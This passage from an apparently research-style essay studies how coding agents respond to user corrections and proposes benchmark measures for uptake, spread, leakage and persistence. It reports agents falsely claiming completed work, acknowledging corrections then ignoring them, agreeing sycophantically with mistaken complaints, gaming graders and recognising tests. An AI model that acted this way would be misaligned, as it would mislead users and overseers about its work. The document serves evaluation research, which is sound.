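These examples come from chat, medicine and science, so applying them to coding agents is conjecture. Training on code often uses tests that cover existing features, so it can penalise an agent for breaking some of them. But if no test simulates a network failure in send_report(), the agent loses no reward by removing its retry loop.

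The least tested explanation is that agents imitate commit messages such as "Address review comments." No one seems to have measured how common such messages are in training data, or whether a model trained without them would mention feedback less often in its work. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning would help test this explanation. If the model already writes "per feedback" before that stage, the reward can't be the original cause, though it might still strengthen the habit.

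### The "You're absolutely right" case

Claude models became known for answering objections with "You're absolutely right". Anthropic tried to stop this through Claude Code's system prompt, which told the model to avoid "over-the-top validation or excessive praise" and gave "You're absolutely right" as an example. According to nilenso, the instruction didn't work well enough to stop the excessive validation. Anthropic removed the instruction, along with the rest of the prompt's section on tone and style, when it released Claude Opus 4.6.

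nilenso credits reinforcement learning against sycophancy for the change. That would fit a habit that training had put into the weights and that a line in the prompt could only partly suppress. Naming the phrase may also have primed the model to use it. But nilenso offers its explanations as conjecture and doesn't count how often the phrase appeared before or after. Because Anthropic removed the whole section at once, the removal doesn't show that this particular habit had gone.

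An agent can say "You're absolutely right" without having checked the complaint. If the price server really does refuse its first connection after an idle night, the agent has agreed with a mistake. An agent can also say it and then do nothing about the complaint, like the agents in Zhou and colleagues' study that acknowledged a correction and then violated it.

### When compliance is performative

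Performative compliance means displaying obedience to feedback beyond, or instead of, doing what it asked. For example, an agent asked to remove the loop from load_prices() might report that it has done so but leave the loop in. Or it might remove the loop and also rename the function load_prices_no_retry(), which displays obedience beyond the requested change. Either display could be a habit unrelated to an audience, so the test also includes whether the display grows when a judge can see it.

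One way to check is to give an agent the same correction in 200 sessions. In half of them, the prompt says that a reviewer will read the comments, and in the other half that a program will delete all comments before the review. Suppose comments about the correction appear in 40 sessions of the first group and 15 of the second. Visibility would then account for 25 of the 40. (These numbers are invented, and no one seems to have run this test on coding agents.)

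Equal rates in the two groups wouldn't rule out training as the cause, because an agent can keep a habit that a judge once rewarded even when no judge is present. To test for this, developers could train two copies of a model, one with a grader that reads complete files and the other with a grader that reads files without comments. They could separately check whether graders reward the display at all by using the design in *Bias in the Loop* (2026), in which one of two identical programs comes with a long note justifying it.

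*AgentSWE* (2026) has examples of agents making a show of the work instead of doing it. Coding agents built or improved other agents over several rounds, then wrote a final report. The record didn't support nine of the reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though this comparison is a little unfair because an admission of failure is hard to contradict. In one case, Qwen3.6 said its web research agent was complete and all its citations resolved, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. The experiment didn't vary what the judge could see, so it covers only half of the test.

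An acknowledgement in the conversation is often useful. "I removed the loop from load_prices() and left the other three functions alone" shows the user how the agent understood "here", and they can quickly compare it with the edit. If the agent only said "Done", they would have to read every changed file to find out. Training an agent to drop all such statements would make its work harder to check.

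The same sentence in a comment above load_prices() would be leakage, and it would become false as soon as somebody edited one of the other three functions. A grader that reads the chat and the files together might reward the sentence in either place, so an agent could learn to acknowledge corrections without learning that the acknowledgment belongs in the chat.

None of this establishes an intent to deceive. "No retries, as requested" is true, and it can come from imitation or priming as easily as from a reward. Training reinforces text that scored well, whether or not the model plans to mislead anyone. Even writing more comments in front of a judge has an innocent explanation, since comments are more useful when someone will read them. A false report of finished work is a serious fault whatever caused it. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, the judge compares the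 agent's report with the actual edits and test results, and is instructed not to infer private intent.

### Remedies in training

He et al. addressed the false claims of compliance by adding two criteria to every rubric. The reply had to be complete and free of odd artifacts, such as very verbose self-evaluation. They report that this solved the problem, but they give examples rather than rates as evidence. For a coding agent, a similar criterion could be that the comments and commit message make sense to someone who hasn't seen the chat. This would complement the reinforcement learning for small edits that Zhu et al. tried, which rewards a short fix but doesn't specifically assess what its comments say.

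Other methods make graders or rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows the grader only the evidence it needs for each criterion. For load_prices(), this could mean removing the comments before the grader checks for a retry loop, so that a claim in a comment couldn't affect the score.

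Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement on a prompt is

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

if that number is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example from the start of this section, λ comes to 0.41, which exactly cancels the bonus. The researchers did not train a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement. It also has to leave valid corrections alone. An agent that lost reward every time it accepted an objection would learn to ignore its users.

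*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (RELIEF; Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model on work that already contains the revision. Two models, Inkling Small and Qwen3.8-27B, built 200 websites. The researchers collected criticism of the sites from several sources, and another agent revised the sites in response. The record of that revision starts from a finished website, so it doesn't show the original model how to write a better one from the initial request.

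The researchers therefore rebuilt the original record. They replayed it and saved the code after each step that wrote to a file, which let them trace every line to the step that last wrote it. They then edited those steps to write the revised lines instead, and replayed the result to confirm that it produced the revised website. They trained the model on these rebuilt records. For load_prices(), this method would produce a training example that goes straight from the user's request to the version without a loop, with no objection or apology in between for the model to imitate.

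The trained models then built 14 new websites, and an agent attempted 184 tasks on them:

| Feedback behind the training | Inkling Small | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| An agent reading the code | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| An agent using the website | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Written comments from users | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Recordings of users | 84.8% | 90.8% |

Models trained with feedback from recordings of users performed best. People who compared the websites also rated these models highest, although the margins were within the range of error. The agent that read the code found about 15 problems per website, compared with two to four from the other sources, and its criticism led to the largest revisions. On Inkling's existing websites, those revisions raised task completion from 81% to 86%, as much as any other source did, but training on them made Inkling worse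 at building new websites. It seems that a large revision can repair a project and still be a poor training example, though the feedback sources differed in both type and amount.

Li and colleagues didn't test whether their method reduces leakage or how the trained models respond to later corrections. They also kept the original reasoning in the rebuilt records, which may not match the revised code. The method copies whatever the revising agent wrote. If that agent put "Fixed per user feedback" in a file, the rebuilt record would show the comment in a first draft, before any feedback, and the model would learn to write it there. Developers would need to remove such comments before training. They would also need to exclude corrections that apply only locally, because a model that learned "Don't retry here" from its training data could leave useful retries out of other people's projects.

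## How to measure a proportionate response

A response can pass the tests without being proportionate, because ordinary tests can miss the deleted loop in send_report() and don't check commit messages. Goel and colleagues measured how much tests miss by putting 1,962 small bugs into code that agents had successfully patched. The tests that decide whether a task counts as solved caught 77.1% of the bugs, while the projects' older tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

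Developers also reject many patches that pass tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by agents without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other code. The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to revise their work, so the rejection rate may be lower today.

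A useful test has to report how often an agent carries out corrections separately from how often it overreaches, because combining test results with a penalty for excess edits can hide which problem an agent has. Suppose one agent carries out 60% of corrections and never overreaches, while another carries out all of them but overreaches in 40% of sessions. If a benchmark averages the share of corrections carried out with the share of sessions free of overreach, both agents score 80%. An agent that ignores every correction still scores 50%, because it never overcorrects. Counting only the sessions in which an agent gets both things right lowers that agent's score to zero, but the other two still tie at 60%, even though the first needs to carry out more corrections and the second needs to make fewer excess edits.

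### What existing tests cover

*UserSWE* (2026) simulates users whose manner changes during a conversation. Wu, Luo and colleagues labelled 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant, 13,530 of which changed code, by how the user described the problem. A user may describe a symptom clearly or vaguely, and may suggest no cause, the right cause or a wrong one. A user who suggests a wrong cause may hold on to it until the agent produces evidence from a test or the code. Of the sessions that changed code, 53% began with a clear symptom and no cause. Only 2.8% began with a mistaken cause.

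The researchers used these sessions to estimate how users move from one manner to another. For each task they drew a sequence of manners in advance, so that every agent met the same changes. They also fixed which facts the user could reveal. The 72 tasks allow five turns when there is one bug to fix and eight when there are two linked ones, and the tests run after every turn. A session that passes all its tests scores

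(K + 1 − k)/K

where K is the turn limit and k the number of turns used, and a session that never passes scores zero. Fixing a bug on the third of five turns therefore scores 0.6. These are the results for six of the eleven agents, with the median number of lines they changed per task:

| Agent | Solved in 1 turn | Solved by turn 8 | Average score | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 80.6% | 0.640 | 572 |
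| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 76.4% | 0.593 | 633 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 81.9% | 0.561 | 723 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 18.1% | 76.4% | 0.537 | 184 |
| GLM-5.3 | 19.4% | 65.3% | 0.496 | 1,146 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 56.9% | 0.391 | 390 |

Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the first turn and GPT-6-Astra did best by the last, so a single-turn test would have ranked the agents differently. With only 72 tasks, many of the gaps between agents could be due to chance. The average score reliably separated 17 of the 55 pairs of agents.

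The score doesn't depend on how much code an agent changed, as long as the tests pass. Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash solved the same share of tasks by the eighth turn, but Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed more than three times as many lines. Some of those lines may be tests or documentation, so the difference doesn't show how much of the change was unnecessary. The score also penalizes questions. A turn without a code edit counts as half a turn, so an agent that stops to ask "Only load_prices(), or the other three as well?" loses 0.1 on a five-turn task. It would lose nothing by guessing unless a test caught the mistake.

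Wu and colleagues also compared their changing users with one who was always clear and always right about the cause. GPT-6-Astra scored 0.656 with the ideal user and 0.580 with the changing ones. Two of the other three agents also did worse with changing users, while Kimi-K3 did slightly better. A test of overcorrection that used only well-phrased corrections would probably overstate how well some agents do.

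In *SWE-Touch*, a simulated user makes deliberately wrong edits while an agent works on a bug. The user changes a few lines of the code the agent is reading and sends a message about the change, up to three times. The researchers kept an edit only if the standard fix passed the tests without it and failed them with it, so the agent has to notice the conflict and deal with it.

Across nine models and 200 tasks, these edits lowered the share of solved tasks by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth. Harmless edits had almost no effect, so the interruption itself didn't cause the drop. Announcing the edit in a message didn't consistently help agents cope with it. Messages without an edit changed four models' results by −2 to +3 points, but agents could have responded to them with unnecessary changes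 that no test caught.

Models that more often revised or removed the user's edit tended to lose less performance. But 28% of the sampled runs in which an agent opposed the edit still failed. Among the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved without the edits but failed with them, it kept the conflicting code in 17.2% and replaced it with something wrong in 37.9%.

Because the conflicting edits are always mistaken, an agent could score well on them by reversing everything a user did. The harmless edits might not expose such an agent either, since they don't solve the task and the agent could succeed without them. A test of proportionate response needs both right and wrong corrections, and it has to penalise an agent for resisting the right ones.

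Other tests cover single parts of the behaviour. *SWE-Together* (2026) counts how much correction an agent needs from a simulated user, weighting explicit corrections more heavily than nudges, but doesn't measure how well the agent responds. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses an "overaction" rubric to score an agent from 4 to 0 on points such as whether it changed only the necessary files and respected the user's prohibitions. The rubric grades one session at a time, so it can't separate what a correction added from what the agent would have done anyway. Zhu and colleagues' excess-edit measure removes comments before comparing two versions of a function, so an agent could write "No retries, as requested" above every line without changing its score. Zhou and colleagues' preference checks don't detect a correction applied too widely.

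### A design with three runs

The design that follows is a proposal made here, and nobody has run it. It gives an agent the same task in three ways, shown for load_prices():

| Run | What the user writes |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Asks for load_prices(), then for an unrelated change |
| Corrected | Asks for load_prices(), then writes "Don't retry here, let the error through", then asks for the unrelated change |
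| Stated at the start | Asks for load_prices() and includes the same sentence in the request, then asks for the unrelated change |

The project already contains load_rates(), load_holidays() and send_report(), each with its own retry loop. The corrected and uncorrected runs should start from the same session, saved just after the agent's first attempt, so that any difference between them comes from what the user wrote next or from chance.

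*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) is a precedent for comparing a corrected run with one where the requirement comes first. Models did 39% worse on average when a user revealed a task over several turns than when the user gave all of it at once. The experiment did not include corrections, and the models it tested are now old, but the size of the drop shows why the comparison is needed. An agent that does badly after a correction may simply be bad at combining instructions that arrive in pieces.

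Some agents won't write a retry loop on their first attempt, so the user has nothing to correct. Researchers could keep only the sessions that contain a loop, but then each agent would be tested on a different selection. They could instead insert a first attempt into the record as though the agent had written it. Every agent would then have the same starting point, but the code might not resemble the agent's own work. In the latitude experiment, a model's tendency to keep an earlier answer disappeared once the prompt attributed the answer to another model, so authorship can matter. Using both methods on some of the tasks would show whether it matters here.

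### Four measures

Before any agent runs, the person who writes the task sorts the possible changes into required, allowed and protected. For load_prices(), removing the loop is required. Deleting an unused import and updating a test that expects three attempts are allowed. The other three loops are protected. Tests can check most of this by replacing fetch() with a version that always fails and counting the calls. There should be one call in load_prices() and three in each of the other functions.

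Uptake is the share of corrected sessions in which the agent makes every required change. Spread is the increase in sessions with unwarranted edits. If E is the share of sessions in which the agent changes something protected or otherwise unwarranted, then

spread = E(corrected) − E(uncorrected).

The run with the requirement stated at the start splits this figure into two parts:

spread = [E(start) − E(uncorrected)] + [E(corrected) − E(start)]

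The first bracket is the effect of the requirement itself, and the second is the effect of receiving it as a correction. A large first bracket means the agent reads requirements too broadly no matter when it receives them. If only the second is large, being corrected causes the overreaction.

No task writer can foresee every unwarranted edit. Goel and colleagues undo one block at a time and rerun the tests, which can find more candidates if the tests also cover the correction. A person still has to check these candidates. Only 43% of the blocks flagged in their study were outside the functions that the developers had changed in their own patches.

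Leakage is the increase in sessions that leave unneeded conversation in an artifact. With L as the share of such sessions,

leakage = L(corrected) − L(start).

The baseline is the run that states the requirement at the start, because an agent can write "no retries, as requested" after any instruction, not just a correction. Subtracting this baseline leaves the cases that the correction added. Researchers should also report L itself, because an agent that leaks in every session would get a leakage of zero by this formula, even though the next developer would still have to read the comments.

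The simplest way to find leaked text is to give the finished files, commit message and pull request description to a reader who hasn't seen the chat, and ask which passages refer to something that isn't in the project. A keyword search for phrases such as "as requested" takes less effort but is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues used a similar search to detect when agents declined to edit. Their first version found 99% of the cases, but only 34% of its hits were correct. Removing the vaguest phrases raised that share to 72%.

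Persistence is the share of sessions with successful uptake in which the correction still holds several requests later. A user might ask for a ten-second time limit in load_prices(), for example, and the agent might bring back the loop when it rewrites the function. The session then fails on persistence, even if the agent later removes the loop again. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) recommends scoring recovery separately, since a late failure could otherwise mean either poor maintenance or poor repair. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), agents followed constraints less well as sessions went on, but the decline was much smaller for rules in a project's policy files than for rules in the user's messages. Persistence should therefore be measured separately for agents that save a correction to such a file.

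A task is useful only if its measures distinguish good behaviour from bad. Before admitting a scenario to their benchmark, Qu and colleagues run cautious, moderate and overeager scripted agents on it, and require the overeager script to set off more of the traps. A similar check here could use one script that ignores the correction, one that removes a single loop, and one that removes all four and comments on it. If the measures don't separate the three, the task needs more work.

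### What to vary

The basic comparison shows how much an agent overcorrects, and changing one feature of the correction at a time can help explain why.

| Feature | Versions to compare | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The agent edits at once, or first reads several unrelated files | Recency |
| Scope | "here", "in load_prices()" or "anywhere in this project" | Misjudged scope |
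| Tone | "Please don't retry here" or "No! Don't retry here" | A trained habit of pleasing the user |
| Wording | "Don't retry here" or "Call fetch(url) once here and let any error reach the caller" | Priming by the forbidden word |
| Correctness | The project's notes support the correction or contradict it | Too much weight on objections |

If an agent applies a correction too widely because the correction is recent, the agent should remove fewer protected loops when other text separates the correction from the edit. A long gap may also make the agent less likely to apply the correction where it should, so the number of protected loops removed needs to be interpreted alongside the rate of correct changes.

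Only in the version with "anywhere in this project" should the agent remove all four loops. This version reveals which agents do well on the others only because they always make the smallest possible edit.

Tone is harder to interpret. An angry user may care more about the problem, which could justify a fuller explanation in the chat, but anger gives no information about load_rates() and doesn't belong in a code comment. If spread or leakage rises with the user's irritation, that is consistent with training rewarding visible obedience but doesn't prove it.

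The note that contradicts the correction can be the one about the price server's first connection after an idle night. The test measures whether the agent mentions this note before or while complying. It also needs a version in which the correction is valid, because an agent that objects just as often in that version isn't using the evidence.

The uncorrected run never sends the agent back to load_prices(), so it can't separate the effect of being corrected from the effect of being asked to make any edit there. A further control can separate them by having the user open with a neutral request to remove the loop, which in this version a colleague wrote months ago.

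### Two agents with the same uptake

The following numbers are invented. Two agents, A and B, each complete 100 sessions of every run:

| Sessions out of 100 | A: uncorrected | A: corrected | A: at the start | B: uncorrected | B: corrected | B: at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| load_prices() makes one attempt | 1 | 92 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 95 |
| Another function lost its loop | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 34 | 12 |
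| Conversation left in an artifact | 2 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 41 | 15 |

A benchmark that tests only load_prices() would give both agents 92%. Agent A has a spread of 9 − 3 = 6 points and a leakage of 11 − 8 = 3 points. Agent B has a spread of 34 − 4 = 30 points and a leakage of 41 − 15 = 26 points. Stating the requirement at the start accounts for 8 of B's 30 points of spread, and the other 22 appear only when the requirement comes as a correction.

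With 100 sessions per run, the margin of error is about ±6.5 points for A's spread and about ±10 for B's. B clearly overcorrects, but A's 6-point spread could be due to chance. Measuring a spread that small would take several hundred sessions per run.

If the researchers then replaced "here" with "in load_prices()" and the number of B's corrected sessions in which another function loses its loop fell from 34 to 13, most of B's spread would come from misjudging what "here" covers. A developer could reduce it by having the harness attach each correction to a function. If the positive wording lowered B's leaky sessions only from 41 to 37, priming probably wouldn't be the main cause of the leakage. But that difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a moderate effect would still be possible.

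The totals also may not show how often the failures occur together. B's 34 sessions with spread might all be among its 41 with leakage, which would suggest a general overreaction, or the two groups might barely overlap. Publishing the results for each session would let readers check the overlap.

### Where the measurements can go wrong

The list of protected changes depends on how someone interprets "here", and developers disagree about such interpretations. METR had its maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrow. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers which of two fixes for the same bug was more faithful to the original code. Their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.69 when they judged which fix was easier to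 review.

For an ambiguous correction, several developers, say five, should independently mark which functions it covers, after reading the project but before seeing any agent's work. If all five exclude send_report(), deleting its loop counts as spread. If they split three to two over load_rates(), including or excluding it is defensible, and the agent should be graded on whether it told the user about the choice. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* similarly has its judge flag verdicts that were a "tough call", so that readers can separate them from the clear cases.

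Model graders could reward the displays that the test is meant to detect, because a comment reading "correct code" biased the model judges that Moon and colleagues tested. Running the code avoids this problem for uptake and most of spread. Where a model has to grade an edit, it should be given the code without comments. Grading leakage requires the comments, so the grader should be given a factual question, such as whether a line mentions a request or an earlier version that the project doesn't contain. A grader asked whether the documentation is helpful might well approve of a phrase like "as requested".

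The choice of grader can also affect the results. In *UserSWE*, one model writes each verdict together with the user's next message, and a model from another company can rewrite both before they take effect. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of what it reviewed and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. Each reviewed the other's work, so the gap may reflect the quality of the verdicts as well as the strictness of the reviewer. Most objections were serious enough to change a score or the next message, and a single model grading alone would have missed those problems.

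Tests can also be too strict. One task in *UserSWE* had a test that called a function by the original developer's name for it, so a correct solution that used another name failed. Wu and colleagues allow a rewritten test in such cases, but only if it passes on the agent's code, still fails on the original code and gets the reviewer's approval. A test for load_prices() should likewise count network calls instead of searching the file for a loop, because an agent could remove the loop and still retry through a helper function.

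Commit messages need special care because they are meant to describe changes. "Remove retry loop from load_prices()" is a good message, but only if the project's history contains the loop. When the requirement comes at the start, there is no loop to remove, so a legitimate message about a removal could appear only in the corrected run and distort the leakage figure by looking like an effect of the correction. The easiest precaution is to have the agent commit only at the end, when both runs should have the same two-line function and the same message would suit both.

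In the run with the requirement at the start, a more explicit opening request could reduce spread by itself. Claude Code stopped overstepping in Qu and colleagues' scenarios when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do. The requirement should therefore be worded identically in both runs, including the word "here". Its meaning may still shift a little, since "here" in an opening request can only refer to code that doesn't exist yet.

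Finally, an agent may behave better because it recognises a test. When Jiang and colleagues repeatedly sent agents only the word "refactor", some identified the conversation as a coding test. Continuation audits reduce this risk by starting from a real session. Researchers cut the session after a completed turn, and another model then plays the user and supplies the tool results. A judge compared these continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the sessions they came from 43% of the time, and scenarios invented from scratch 29% of the time. In 900 continuations, the agents expressed only five suspicions of being tested, none with certainty.

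The same method would suit the three-run design. Researchers could take real sessions in which a user corrected an agent, cut them just before the correction, and continue each one with and without it. They would need the project's code to run the tests, which may be recoverable because the sessions in *SWE-chat* come from public repositories. But an agent can suspect it is being evaluated without saying so. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing the agent's spread and leakage in the continued sessions with its spread and leakage after corrections in ordinary use.
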